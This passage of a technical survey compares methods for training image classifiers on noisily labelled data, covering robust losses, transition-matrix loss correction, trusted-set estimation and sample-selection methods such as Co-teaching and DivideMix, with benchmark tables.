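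Hu and Ma suspect that when a network memorises a wrong label, it also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes, which the pairwise comparison would penalise. If the label has a probability of 0.01 and another class rises from 0.001 to 0.005, the ratio of the label's probability to the sum of the two falls from 0.91 to 0.67. Their final losses, the balanced exponential function (BEF) and balanced quadratic function (BQF), add the two constructions together and are named after the formula for the slope of h and g. On CIFAR-100N, target separation alone did much worse than the combination.

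### The July 2026 comparison

Hu and Ma also published a broad comparison, training an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The instance-dependent noise is artificial, and the two columns with an N use human labels.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-10, class-dependent 40% | CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 40% | CIFAR-10N worst | CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 40% | CIFAR-100N |
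|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 | 61.8 | 41.9 | 49.7 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 82.3 | 72.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 79.4 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 73.7 | 39.7 | 48.5 |
| LogitClip | 70.0 | 73.3 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 38.1 | 48.1 |
| Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) | 69.5 | 65.4 | 64.9 | 65.7 | 19.2 | 22.8 |
| NCE + reverse cross-entropy | 85.9 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 79.8 | 57.3 | 55.1 |
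| NCE + asymmetric generalised cross-entropy | 86.1 | 78.7 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 58.6 | 55.7 |
| Active negative loss | 87.0 | 77.9 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 56.8 |
| Joint asymmetric loss | 87.1 | 79.7 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| BQF | 87.6 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 81.8 | 64.1 | 59.8 |

BEF was about as accurate as BQF, though slightly better on both human-labelled sets. Under symmetric and instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, the newest losses gained almost 30 points over cross-entropy, but the older combinations with NCE had already achieved much of that gain. On CIFAR-10, the 2026 losses improved on the joint asymmetric loss by a point or less in most columns.

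The ranking is not final. Hu and Ma left out ANTIDOTE, for which Birrell and Ebrahimi report 84.6% with 40% class-dependent flips on CIFAR-10, 3.5 points above BQF. BQF reached 84.2% when Hu and Ma tuned it for that noise. Results for older losses also depend on the settings. At 40% symmetric noise, LogitClip reached 79.2% in Birrell and Ebrahimi's table but only 70.0% here.

Good features also help more than a better loss. On CIFAR-100N, the linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features beat every loss in the table by more than 20 points. On Clothing1M, where training started from ImageNet weights, BEF reached 70.0% and cross-entropy 68.0%.

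### When robust losses fail

Some losses still fail with many classes. Symmetric cross-entropy and LogitClip both helped on CIFAR-10 under instance-dependent noise but did worse than plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. The rescaled MAE and α-MAE avoid this weakness, but a loss that works with ten classes may need different settings for a hundred.

Human labelling errors are a harder problem. On CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, generalised cross-entropy was 16 points more accurate than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100N, which has labels from human annotators and a similar noise rate, it gained only two points, and the best losses gained about ten.

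Ou and Zhang's measurements suggest why. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, MAE gave correctly labelled examples more than three times the average weight of mislabelled ones. With human errors the ratio was only 1.3, probably because people mislabel images that resemble the wrong class. The network then gives the wrong label a fairly high probability, so the mislabelled example gets a similar weight to a correctly labelled one.

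The theorem has little bearing on large networks because it concerns the average loss over all possible data, in which each input would appear with all its possible labels. In a real training set, most inputs appear once, with one label. A network that has memorised every label has an MAE of zero, the lowest possible value, so memorisation minimises the training loss under MAE just as it does under cross-entropy. Ghosh and colleagues extended their result to finite data only for models of limited capacity, so it gives no useful limit for a network that can memorise every label.

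The robustness of large networks therefore depends on how training proceeds. When Ou and Zhang trained on noisy MNIST labels for a long time at a constant learning rate, the network eventually memorised the wrong labels even with MAE. Once it had learned the correctly labelled examples, their weights in the gradient fell towards zero and the wrongly labelled examples dominated. But cross-entropy became robust when Ou and Zhang raised or lowered the learning rate.

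The training schedule can matter more than the loss. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues held the learning rate constant until near the end of training on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy at 80% symmetric noise rose from 21.5% to 38.5%. With 40% class-dependent flips, accuracy with the unhinged loss rose from 42.6% to 64.8%, higher than with any loss in the July comparison.

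## Correcting the loss with estimated error rates

Robust losses reduce the influence of labels that look wrong, but they don't account for which mistakes annotators tend to make. A developer who knows the transition matrix T, which holds the probability of each label for each true class, can adjust the loss so that training on noisy labels aims at the same classifier as training on clean ones. This can work even when a wrong label is more common than the right one, whereas classifiers trained with the other defences learn the wrong answer in that case.

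### Backward correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) gave the two-class version in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Let a be the share of class 1 that carries the label 2, and b the share of class 2 that carries the label 1. Write L₁ and L₂ for the ordinary losses of a prediction against the two labels. The corrected loss for an example labelled 1 is

((1 − b)L₁ − aL₂)/(1 − a − b)

and the formula for label 2 swaps the roles of the classes. Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

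Suppose there are two classes, 20% of the labels in each are wrong, and the model gives an example's label a probability of 0.9. The cross-entropy is 0.105 for this label and 2.303 for the other. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.105 − 0.2 × 2.303)/0.6 = −0.627. If the example had the other label, the corrected loss would be 3.035. If the first label is the true one, it appears 80% of the time and the other appears 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the loss on the clean label.

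Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to any number of classes. They put the losses for all K labels in a vector and multiply it by T⁻¹. Averaging over the noise multiplies the vector by T, which cancels the inverse. They call the method backward correction because it reverses the noise.

The correction requires T to have an inverse, and T has none if exactly half the cats are labelled "dog" and half the dogs "cat". Near that noise level, the corrected losses become very large. At 40% noise, the two corrected losses in the example are −4.29 and 6.70, although their average, weighted by how often each label occurs, is still 0.105. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise.

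The negative values cause a worse problem because they make backward correction reward memorisation more strongly than cross-entropy does. The corrected loss averages to the clean-label loss only if similar inputs appear with both labels, and a large network can fit each training image's single label separately. At 20% noise, the corrected loss for that label falls from −0.63 to −1.52 as the model's probability for it rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and it keeps falling without limit, whereas cross-entropy never goes below zero.

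### Forward correction

Forward correction applies the noise to the model's predictions instead of changing the loss function. For label j, the loss is −log(Σ_i T_ij p_i), where p_i is the model's probability for class i. In the example, the predicted probability of the label is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the loss is 0.30.

The forward loss is never negative. Unlike the backward loss, it does not average to the clean loss, but Patrini and colleagues proved that it has its minimum at the same predictions as the clean loss, assuming unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the true class probabilities. The average forward loss is lowest when the noisy-label probabilities implied by the model match the real ones. If T has an inverse, that happens only when the model's class probabilities are the true ones.

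Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections with the class-dependent label flips commonly used for CIFAR-10 and with flips within the broader groups of CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy in percent from single training runs. The column headings give the probability that a label in an affected class is flipped, so at 60% most cats are labelled "dog".

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
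|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0 | 53.6 | 63.5 | 17.1 |
| Backward, true T | 84.4 | 74.3 | 53.8 | 36.8 |
| Forward, true T | 89.9 | 87.6 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Backward, estimated T | 86.4 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 18.5 |
| Forward, estimated T | 90.1 | 77.6 | 64.2 | 15.9 |

With the true matrix, forward correction came within three points of the accuracy of cross-entropy trained on clean labels, which reached 90.1% and 68.5%. Under mild noise, backward correction did worse than no correction. Patrini and colleagues suspect that the matrix inversion or the altered shape of the loss is the cause. Most developers have to estimate T, so the last row matters most to them.

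### Estimating the matrix from noisy labels

The classic estimate relies on anchor points, examples that certainly belong to one class. If an image is certainly a cat, the probability that it is labelled "dog" equals the entry of T for cats labelled "dog". Patrini and colleagues train a network on the noisy labels with cross-entropy, then pick an image to which it gives a high probability of the label "cat". They usually take the image at the 97th percentile instead of the highest, to avoid relying on a single extreme image. The network's probabilities for that image become the "cat" row of T. After doing this for every class, they train again with the corrected loss.

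The estimate is accurate only if the network's probabilities are. If the network has memorised the training labels, it may give the chosen image a probability of 0.95 for "cat" even though 40% of cats have other labels. The matrix then implies that only 5% of cats are mislabelled, and the correction has almost no effect.

Later methods reduce this dependence in different ways:

- T-revision starts from approximate anchor points and adds an adjustment to T, which it trains together with the classifier.
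- Dual T inserts the network's predicted class between the true class and the label. This splits T into two matrices, and counting how often each predicted class goes with each label gives one of them without relying on the network's probabilities.
- VolMinNet trains T and the classifier together and, among the matrices that explain the labels, prefers the one whose rows enclose the smallest volume.

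The transition matrix T can also be estimated from the counts in confident learning. Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-Based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning*, compared several estimators under one training set-up. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, plain cross-entropy reached 46.6% accuracy. Forward correction reached 58.8% with anchor points, 71.8% with Dual T and 46.1% with VolMinNet.

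Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* that T-revision's adjustment can make entries of T negative, which can lead to negative losses and unstable training. They propose two variants to prevent this. Their paper is a university course project on small image sets, so it is better evidence for the problem than for the proposed fixes.

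### Using a small trusted set

A few examples with reliable labels make T much easier to estimate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, train a network on the untrusted labels, then average its predicted label probabilities over the trusted examples of each class. The average for the trusted cats is the "cat" row of T. They then train a new network, using ordinary cross-entropy on the trusted examples and forward correction on the rest.

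The average is a valid estimate if the noisy label depends only on the input, not on the true label. This holds whenever each input has only one possible true class. The method needs no anchor points because it averages over typical members of a class instead of using perfect ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested eleven levels of label corruption, from none to total, with 5%, 10% or 25% of the data trusted. The table shows the test error in percent, averaged over the eleven levels.

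| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Twitter word classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all data | 42.6 | 53.7 | 41.5 |
| Trusted examples only | 29.4 | 67.3 | 25.3 |
| Forward, T from anchor points | 23.0 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Forward, T from trusted examples | 6.9 | 30.2 | 18.4 |

These averages include corruption levels that developers would rarely meet, where most labels are wrong, but the order of the methods is still informative. The Twitter task was to label words by part of speech, with 25 classes and only about 1,300 tweets. On this task, using the anchor-point estimate gave worse results than ignoring the noise.

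The number of clean examples needed depends on the precision required. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound on the error of each entry in T. One term of the bound is 2exp(−2ε²k), where k is the number of clean examples per class and ε is the tolerated error. For an error of 0.1, this term falls below 5% with about 185 clean examples per class. The bound is conservative, and Kye and colleagues found that using fewer examples did not necessarily lower accuracy. Their method re-estimates T at every training step from a small clean batch, using a second output layer that predicts the noisy labels. This takes one backward pass per step, while competing methods based on meta-learning need at least three.

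Trusted labels are also valuable as training data. On Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues computed T from about 50,000 images that had both a noisy and a checked label. Forward correction then reached 69.8% accuracy, 0.9 points above cross-entropy. Fine-tuning that model on the checked labels raised accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 75.2% for training on the checked labels alone.

### How an error in T moves the decision boundary

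With two classes, a perfectly fitted corrected model chooses class 1 when the probability of the label 1 exceeds (1 − a + b)/2. In the earlier example, where the noise labels 40% of trucks as automobiles and labels all automobiles correctly, the correct threshold for the label "truck" is 0.3. A picture that is a truck with probability p carries that label with probability 0.6p, so the model chooses "truck" when p is above 0.5, which is the correct boundary. The table shows the boundary for other estimates of the error rates.

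| Estimated share of trucks labelled "automobile" | Model chooses "truck" when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 40% (correct) | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.42 |

If the estimate captures half the error, the correction thus removes half the bias. Only the difference between a and b affects the boundary between two classes, so misjudging symmetric noise doesn't move the boundary and distorts only the model's confidence. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) used the same relationship to show that simple class-weighted methods, such as weighted logistic regression, can tolerate class-dependent noise.

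With more classes, the ratios between entries matter. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that forward correction treats another class j as a better explanation than the given label k when the model's probability for j is more than T_kk/T_jk times its probability for k. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, this ratio is 13.5. If the estimated entries are off by up to 10%, the ratio can be anywhere from about 11 to 16.5. In the paper's experiments, errors in the off-diagonal entries disrupted the comparison more than equally large errors on the diagonal.

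### Why the true matrix is not enough

Several studies have found that networks trained with loss correction still memorise wrong labels even when the correction uses the true matrix T. For years before that, researchers had mostly blamed the method's weak results on poor estimates of T.

This is because forward correction changes the cross-entropy gradient, p − y, by replacing the one-hot label y with r, the probability of each true class given the label, the current prediction and T. Suppose the model in the two-class example gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1. Then r for that label is 0.8 × 0.1/0.26 = 0.31, and the gradient on its score is −0.21 instead of −0.90. The gradient is less than a quarter as large, but training still raises the wrong label's score until the network gives that label a probability of 1, so in this case forward correction delays memorisation but doesn't prevent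 it.

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any T, a network that has completely fitted the forward loss assigns each training image to the class most likely to produce its given label. Under symmetric noise that class is the given label itself, so the corrected network memorises the same labels as an uncorrected one. In the paper's CIFAR experiments with the true T, accuracy peaked early and then fell to the level of training without correction.

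Under symmetric noise below the threshold, the weaker influence of wrong labels on training is a more plausible reason for the early advantage than the one Feng and colleagues give. They attribute it to ambiguous inputs whose most likely label differs from their most likely class, but at this noise level the two are always the same.

Bae and colleagues also tested the true matrix, which gave 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. This was better than cross-entropy but 14 points below the Dual T estimate. A more accurate matrix does not guarantee a more accurate classifier, because other parts of training can matter more.

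The decline is sometimes smaller. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained with the true matrix for 200 epochs and reached a final accuracy of 89.1% on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, against 90.0% with early stopping. At 80% noise the figures were 68.4% and 72.0%. Patrini and colleagues got their near-perfect results with fairly small networks and at most 150 epochs, which probably limited memorisation. Their 60% flips also left much more for the matrix to correct.

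### A lower bound on the training loss

Toner and Storkey (2023) note in *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* that random errors are unpredictable, so even a model that knows every true class and the exact noise rate has a positive average loss on noisy labels. A training loss well below that value therefore indicates that the network has fitted the errors.

If each input has one possible true class and the noise is symmetric, the best achievable average loss is the entropy of the label:

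B = −(1 − η) ln(1 − η) − η ln(η/(K − 1))

For ten classes and 40% noise, a perfect model would have a forward loss of 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 3.114, or about 1.55. A network that has memorised every label has a cross-entropy of 0 and a forward loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Forward correction thus raises the minimum loss from 0 to 0.51, which is still far below the perfect model's loss. With two classes, the minimum is also 0.51, and a perfect model's loss is 0.67.

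Toner and Storkey keep the loss from falling far below a threshold B by training on |L − B|, where L is the average loss of a batch. When L is above B, training proceeds normally. When L drops below B, the gradient changes sign and the next step raises the loss again. Calculating B requires only the noise rate and the number of classes, not the full matrix of error rates, and adds almost no computing time. An earlier method used the same loss but had no rule for choosing B.

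The table gives clean accuracy in percent without the bound, then with it. In the last column, each wrong label comes from the same broader group of CIFAR-100 classes as the correct one.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, within groups 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.9 / 76.0 | 52.3 / 50.9 | 35.3 / 39.9 | 42.4 / 34.7 |
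| Forward correction | 75.1 / 82.2 | 56.9 / 56.1 | 43.7 / 50.2 | 41.4 / 43.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 60.0 / 79.0 | 60.0 / 59.4 | 44.9 / 50.3 | 39.4 / 46.5 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 59.0 / 84.7 | 55.9 / 55.5 | 38.7 / 47.1 | 43.3 / 50.0 |

The bound helped every loss at 40% symmetric noise but none at 20% on CIFAR-100. With the bound, symmetric cross-entropy beat forward correction on CIFAR-10, so knowing the noise rate was more useful there than knowing the transition matrix.

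Cross-entropy lost almost eight points in the last column because the formula assumes symmetric noise, which has the highest entropy for a given noise rate. With 100 classes and 40% noise, it gives B = 2.51. If the errors are spread evenly over the other four classes in a group of five, the best achievable loss is only 1.23, so the bound stops the network from learning well before it reaches that loss. For ambiguous data such as medical images, the bound can instead be lower than the best achievable loss.

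Accuracy was highest when the estimated noise rate was close to the true rate, often slightly above it. Underestimates led to overfitting. In the later tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, forward correction with the added bound came within half a point of early stopping in all four symmetric settings. They had used clean images to choose the stopping epoch, so the bound is a reasonable substitute for a developer who has none.

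### Adding other defences to the correction

Bae and colleagues weighted each example instead of using the forward loss. The weight is the model's predicted probability for the labelled class divided by the implied probability of that label. In the two-class example, the weight is 0.9/0.74 = 1.22 if the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, and 0.1/0.26 = 0.38 if it gives 0.1. Their method, RENT, draws examples into each batch with probability proportional to these weights. It beat forward correction in 42 of 48 comparisons on CIFAR data with artificial noise. At 50% symmetric noise with the true matrix, RENT reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for forward correction.

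Feng and colleagues combined forward correction with pretraining on unlabelled images and with mixup. At a nominal 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, training the whole pretrained network this way reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for forward correction alone. Freezing the features and training only a linear classifier did better under heavy noise, reaching 82.5% at a nominal 90%. Feng and colleagues call these results fully competitive with methods that select examples, which is generous, because DivideMix was more accurate at every noise level below 90%, including 94.6% at 50%. It was also more accurate on Clothing1M, at 74.8% against 72.2%.

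In their tests on frozen features, where memorisation is not an obstacle, forward correction with the true matrix improved accuracy, mostly at high noise. Its larger and more consistent benefit was better calibration. A developer who needs reliable probabilities may therefore want the correction even when it hardly changes the predicted classes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues use the probabilities r that forward correction already computes. If the class with the highest r differs from the label, their method pushes that class's score above the highest score among the other classes. The push is weak in doubtful cases, where the two highest values of r are nearly equal. With the true matrix T, this raised final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.4% to 75.4% at 80% symmetric noise, and from 87.5% to 90.2% with 40% class-dependent flips. With a Dual T estimate, accuracy was 71.6% and 87.5%, about three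 to four points lower than with the true matrix. The researchers tuned the method on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

### When correction fails

Correction works best with few classes, many examples per class and label errors that depend mainly on the true class. In CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, each class has about 200 mislabelled training images spread over the 99 other labels, so the average off-diagonal entry of the error-rate matrix is estimated from about two images. In the 60% column above, replacing the true matrix with an estimate lowered the accuracy of forward correction from 68.4% to 15.9%, below plain cross-entropy. If errors stay within small groups of similar classes, a developer who knows the groups can set most entries to zero and estimate only the rest.

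Instance-dependent noise, where each input has its own matrix of error rates, is even harder to correct for. If an image is labelled "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, it may clearly show a cat but be mislabelled often, or it may be ambiguous and have no labelling errors. Distinguishing these cases using only noisy labels requires strong further assumptions.

Correcting the loss with a single matrix gives only small gains when the label errors are human. In Bae and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10N, forward correction with anchor points raised accuracy on the worst labels from 60.4% to 64.5% and lowered it slightly on the majority-vote labels. Of two methods that estimate a separate matrix for each input, PDN reached only 57.5% on the worst labels and BLTM reached 65.8%, little better than the single matrix.

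## Selecting, relabelling or discarding suspect examples

The methods in this section check each example separately during training, then discard the suspect ones, give them less weight or change their labels. Most use an example's loss to decide whether it is suspect. Loss correction uses average error rates, so it cannot identify which of two pictures labelled "cat" really shows a dog.

### The small-loss criterion

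The small-loss criterion treats examples with a low training loss as probably labelled correctly. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, proved that it holds under certain conditions. They assumed that each input has one true class and that errors depend only on that class, so an input of class i is labelled j with probability T_ij. With unlimited data, a network that minimises cross-entropy on the noisy labels learns to predict these probabilities. The label j then has a loss of −ln T_jj if it is correct, and −ln T_ij if it is wrong and the true class is i. Among examples with the same label, the correct ones therefore have the lower loss if each diagonal entry of the matrix T is the largest in its row and column.

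The gap between the losses of correct and wrong labels depends on the kind of noise. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the losses are 0.51 for correct labels and 3.11 for wrong ones. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog" and 40% of dogs are labelled "cat", the losses are 0.51 and 0.92. Gui and colleagues also showed that correct labels still have the lower loss if the network's probabilities are off by less than half the difference between the two entries of T. That margin is 0.28 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

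The theorem describes a network that has learned how often each label occurs rather than fitted individual labels. A real network resembles this for only part of its training. At the start, every example's loss is close to ln K, whether or not its label is correct. The criterion is most useful after this stage and before the network memorises the wrong labels.

The proof compares only examples with the same label. Suppose there are ten classes, 40% of foxes keep their label, 45% of wolves are labelled "dog", and the other errors are spread evenly. A correctly labelled fox then has a loss of 0.92 and a wolf labelled "dog" has 0.80, so ranking all examples together by loss would rate the wrong label as more reliable. Gui and colleagues therefore select within each label, using each example's average loss over the whole of training. They also keep slightly fewer examples than the noise rate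 implies. With their suggested setting, they keep 76% of a class with 20% wrong labels and 52% of a class with 40%.

### MentorNet and Co-teaching

Early methods turned the criterion into weights. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, trained a second network to set the weight of each example in the main network's loss. Its inputs are the example's loss, the difference between that loss and a running average, the label, and how far training has progressed. It can learn its weights from a small set with known correct labels, or imitate a fixed rule such as

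weight = 1 − (loss − λ₁)/λ₂, limited to between 0 and 1

With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, an example with a loss of 0.41 keeps its full weight, one with a loss of 2.41 gets a weight of 0.3, and one with a loss above 3 gets a weight of 0. Training with this rule amounts to minimising a loss that levels off at λ₁ + λ₂/2, here 2, so it is closely related to the truncated losses described earlier. For the first fifth of training, the method drops examples at random, regardless of their loss, because the main network's predictions are not yet stable.

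A network that chooses its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. If it accepts a wrong label once, it trains on that label, the loss falls, and it is more likely to accept the label again. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to break this loop with two networks that have the same design but different random starting weights. For each batch:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the batch.
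2. Each network picks the examples with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the examples that the other one picked.

In epoch t, each network picks a share of the batch equal to 1 − η × min(t/10, 1), where η is the noise rate. At 40% noise and a batch size of 128, it picks 123 examples in the first epoch, 102 in the fifth, and 77 from the tenth onwards. The share starts high because the networks have not yet begun to memorise wrong labels, and falls before they do. Since the two networks make somewhat different mistakes, a mislabelled example that has a low loss in one may still have a high loss in the other.

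The table gives the original test accuracies in percent, averaged over the last ten epochs. The MentorNet results use a fixed rule that needs no clean labels.

| Data set and noise | Plain training | MentorNet | Forward correction | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9 | 71.1 | 59.8 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pairflip 45% | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.6 | 72.6 |
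| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6 | 52.1 | 61.9 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, pairflip 45% | 32.0 | 31.6 | 1.6 | 34.8 |

The second network helped most with pairflip noise on CIFAR-10, where the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples are closest. At 20% symmetric noise, forward correction did better than Co-teaching on both data sets, probably because Co-teaching discards a fifth of the data.

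### DivideMix

Discarding an example also discards the image, which may be useful even if its label is wrong. DivideMix keeps the image and removes only the label. It then applies semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together. The method of Li and colleagues has these steps:

1. **Warm-up.** Train two networks on all the data with cross-entropy, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100. With class-dependent noise, add a penalty for confident predictions, because otherwise most losses fall to nearly zero and the next step fails.
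2. **Fit a mixture.** At the start of each later epoch, compute every training example's loss and fit two overlapping bell curves to the distribution. The probability w that an example belongs to the curve with the lower mean is the estimated probability that its label is correct.
3. **Split the data.** Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled. Each network trains on the split made from the other network's losses.
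4. **Correct the kept labels.** Replace the label y with wy + (1 − w)p, where p is the network's average prediction over two altered copies of the image. Then sharpen the result by squaring each probability and rescaling the squares to add up to 1.
5. **Guess the missing labels.** Average both networks' predictions for the unlabelled image and sharpen the average in the same way.
6. **Train on blends.** Apply mixup to the combined batch, with cross-entropy for the labelled part and squared error for the unlabelled part. A further term discourages the network from putting every image in one class.

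Suppose the two curves are equally common, with means of 0.4 and 2.4 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8. A cat labelled "dog" has a loss of 1.2, which gives w = 0.58, so the label stays. If the network's probabilities for cat, dog and fox are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the corrected and sharpened label is 0.83 "dog" and 0.16 "cat", which still puts most of the weight on the wrong class. With a loss of 2.0, w would be 0.01 and the label would be dropped. If the two networks' average probabilities, in the same order, were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the image's new label would be 0.95 "cat".

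The table shows the original peak accuracies, in percent, under symmetric noise. Co-teaching+ is a 2019 variant that trains only on examples where the two networks disagree. The one-network column shows DivideMix with a single network that splits its own data.

| Data set and nominal noise | Cross-entropy | Co-teaching+ | DivideMix, one network | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.8 | 89.5 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
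| CIFAR-10, 50% | 79.4 | 85.7 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 62.9 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 42.7 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 62.0 | 65.6 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 46.7 | 51.8 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 19.9 | 27.9 | 56.7 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 10.1 | 13.7 | 27.7 | 31.5 |

Unlike plain training, DivideMix lost at most about one point of accuracy after its peak in these tests. Most of the gain came from the unlabelled images and the blending, since splitting the data with one network and applying a standard semi-supervised method already reached 89.7% on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. The second network added between 0.6 and 4 points, partly because two predictions were averaged at test time. Correcting the kept labels mattered most with 40% class-dependent flips, where leaving it out lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 87.7%.

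These results were long the standard for other methods. But on the worst human labels of CIFAR-10N, DivideMix is now less accurate than a linear classifier on DINOv2 features.

### How a model's mistakes come back as labels

Relabelling suspect examples can help training more than discarding them or lowering their weight, but it can also do more harm. For example, a cat labelled "dog" and a correctly labelled dog that looks like a cat may both have a high loss. Discarding both pictures removes one error and one useful example, and lowering their weight has the same two effects to a smaller degree. Relabelling both as "cat" corrects the first label but makes the second one wrong.

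Suppose a method flags 1,000 examples, of which 850 are mislabelled, and the network picks the right class for 80% of the mislabelled ones. Relabelling with the network's predictions corrects 680 labels, leaves 170 wrong and replaces the 150 correct labels with wrong ones. The share of wrong labels in this group falls from 85% to 32%. But the remaining wrong labels match errors the network already makes, so they are easy for it to learn.

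Repeated relabelling can turn a doubtful guess into a confident label. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, sharpening raises "cat" to 0.69. If the network learns that target and the method sharpens its new prediction, the probability rises to 0.83, and another round raises it to 0.96, although the network has received no new information about the picture. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

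In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019) replaced all labels with the network's predictions after 40 epochs of ordinary training. The network then fit its own wrong predictions. But its loss on the original labels became a good way to detect wrong labels, because its predictions still agreed with most of the correct labels and few of the wrong ones. This loss separated the correct labels from the wrong ones even when the errors were between similar classes, where the losses from ordinary training overlapped heavily.

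Ortego and colleagues therefore used relabelling only to find the errors. They then removed the suspect labels and trained a new network with semi-supervised learning, which separated correct from wrong labels more accurately, and trained a third network using that split. Protecting against confirmation bias this way takes a lot of training, with the three stages totalling 575 epochs on CIFAR-100.

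### The noise rate and the cost of a second network

Co-teaching needs the noise rate to decide how many examples to drop. Han and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with wrong values for this rate. The columns give the share of examples dropped as a multiple of the true noise rate, and the cells give test accuracy in percent.

| Noise | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 94.9 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
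| Symmetric 50% | 75.9 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
| Pairflip 45% | 66.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |

Dropping a somewhat larger share of examples than the noise rate worked best, because the examples with the lowest losses in a batch always include a few wrong labels. Overestimating the noise rate by a quarter raised accuracy, while underestimating it by a quarter lowered accuracy by up to ten points. At 50% noise, however, dropping 1.5 times the noise rate left only a quarter of the data, and accuracy fell sharply. MNIST is easy to learn from few examples, so the best share to drop may be smaller on harder data.

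Even when Co-teaching is given the correct noise rate, the share of wrong labels varies from batch to batch. With 40% wrong labels and batches of 128, it drops 51 examples from each batch, but about 95% of batches contain between 40 and 62 wrong labels. Sun and colleagues criticise fixed shares per batch for this reason.

DivideMix doesn't need the noise rate for its split, because its mixture model adapts to the losses, but it has other settings that depend on the noise. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight of the unlabelled examples, and the best value on CIFAR-10 rose from 0 at 20% noise to 50 at 90%. On CIFAR-100 it was 25 at 20% noise and 150 above that. DivideMix also has to compute the loss of the whole training set before every epoch, which is slow for large data sets.

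Training two networks takes roughly twice the time and memory of training one. In *Jump-teaching*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues measured 4,160 images per second and 0.68 gigabytes of peak memory for plain training, compared with 1,810 images per second and 1.53 gigabytes for Co-teaching. DivideMix took 5.2 hours on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments, compared with 4.3 for Co-teaching+.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

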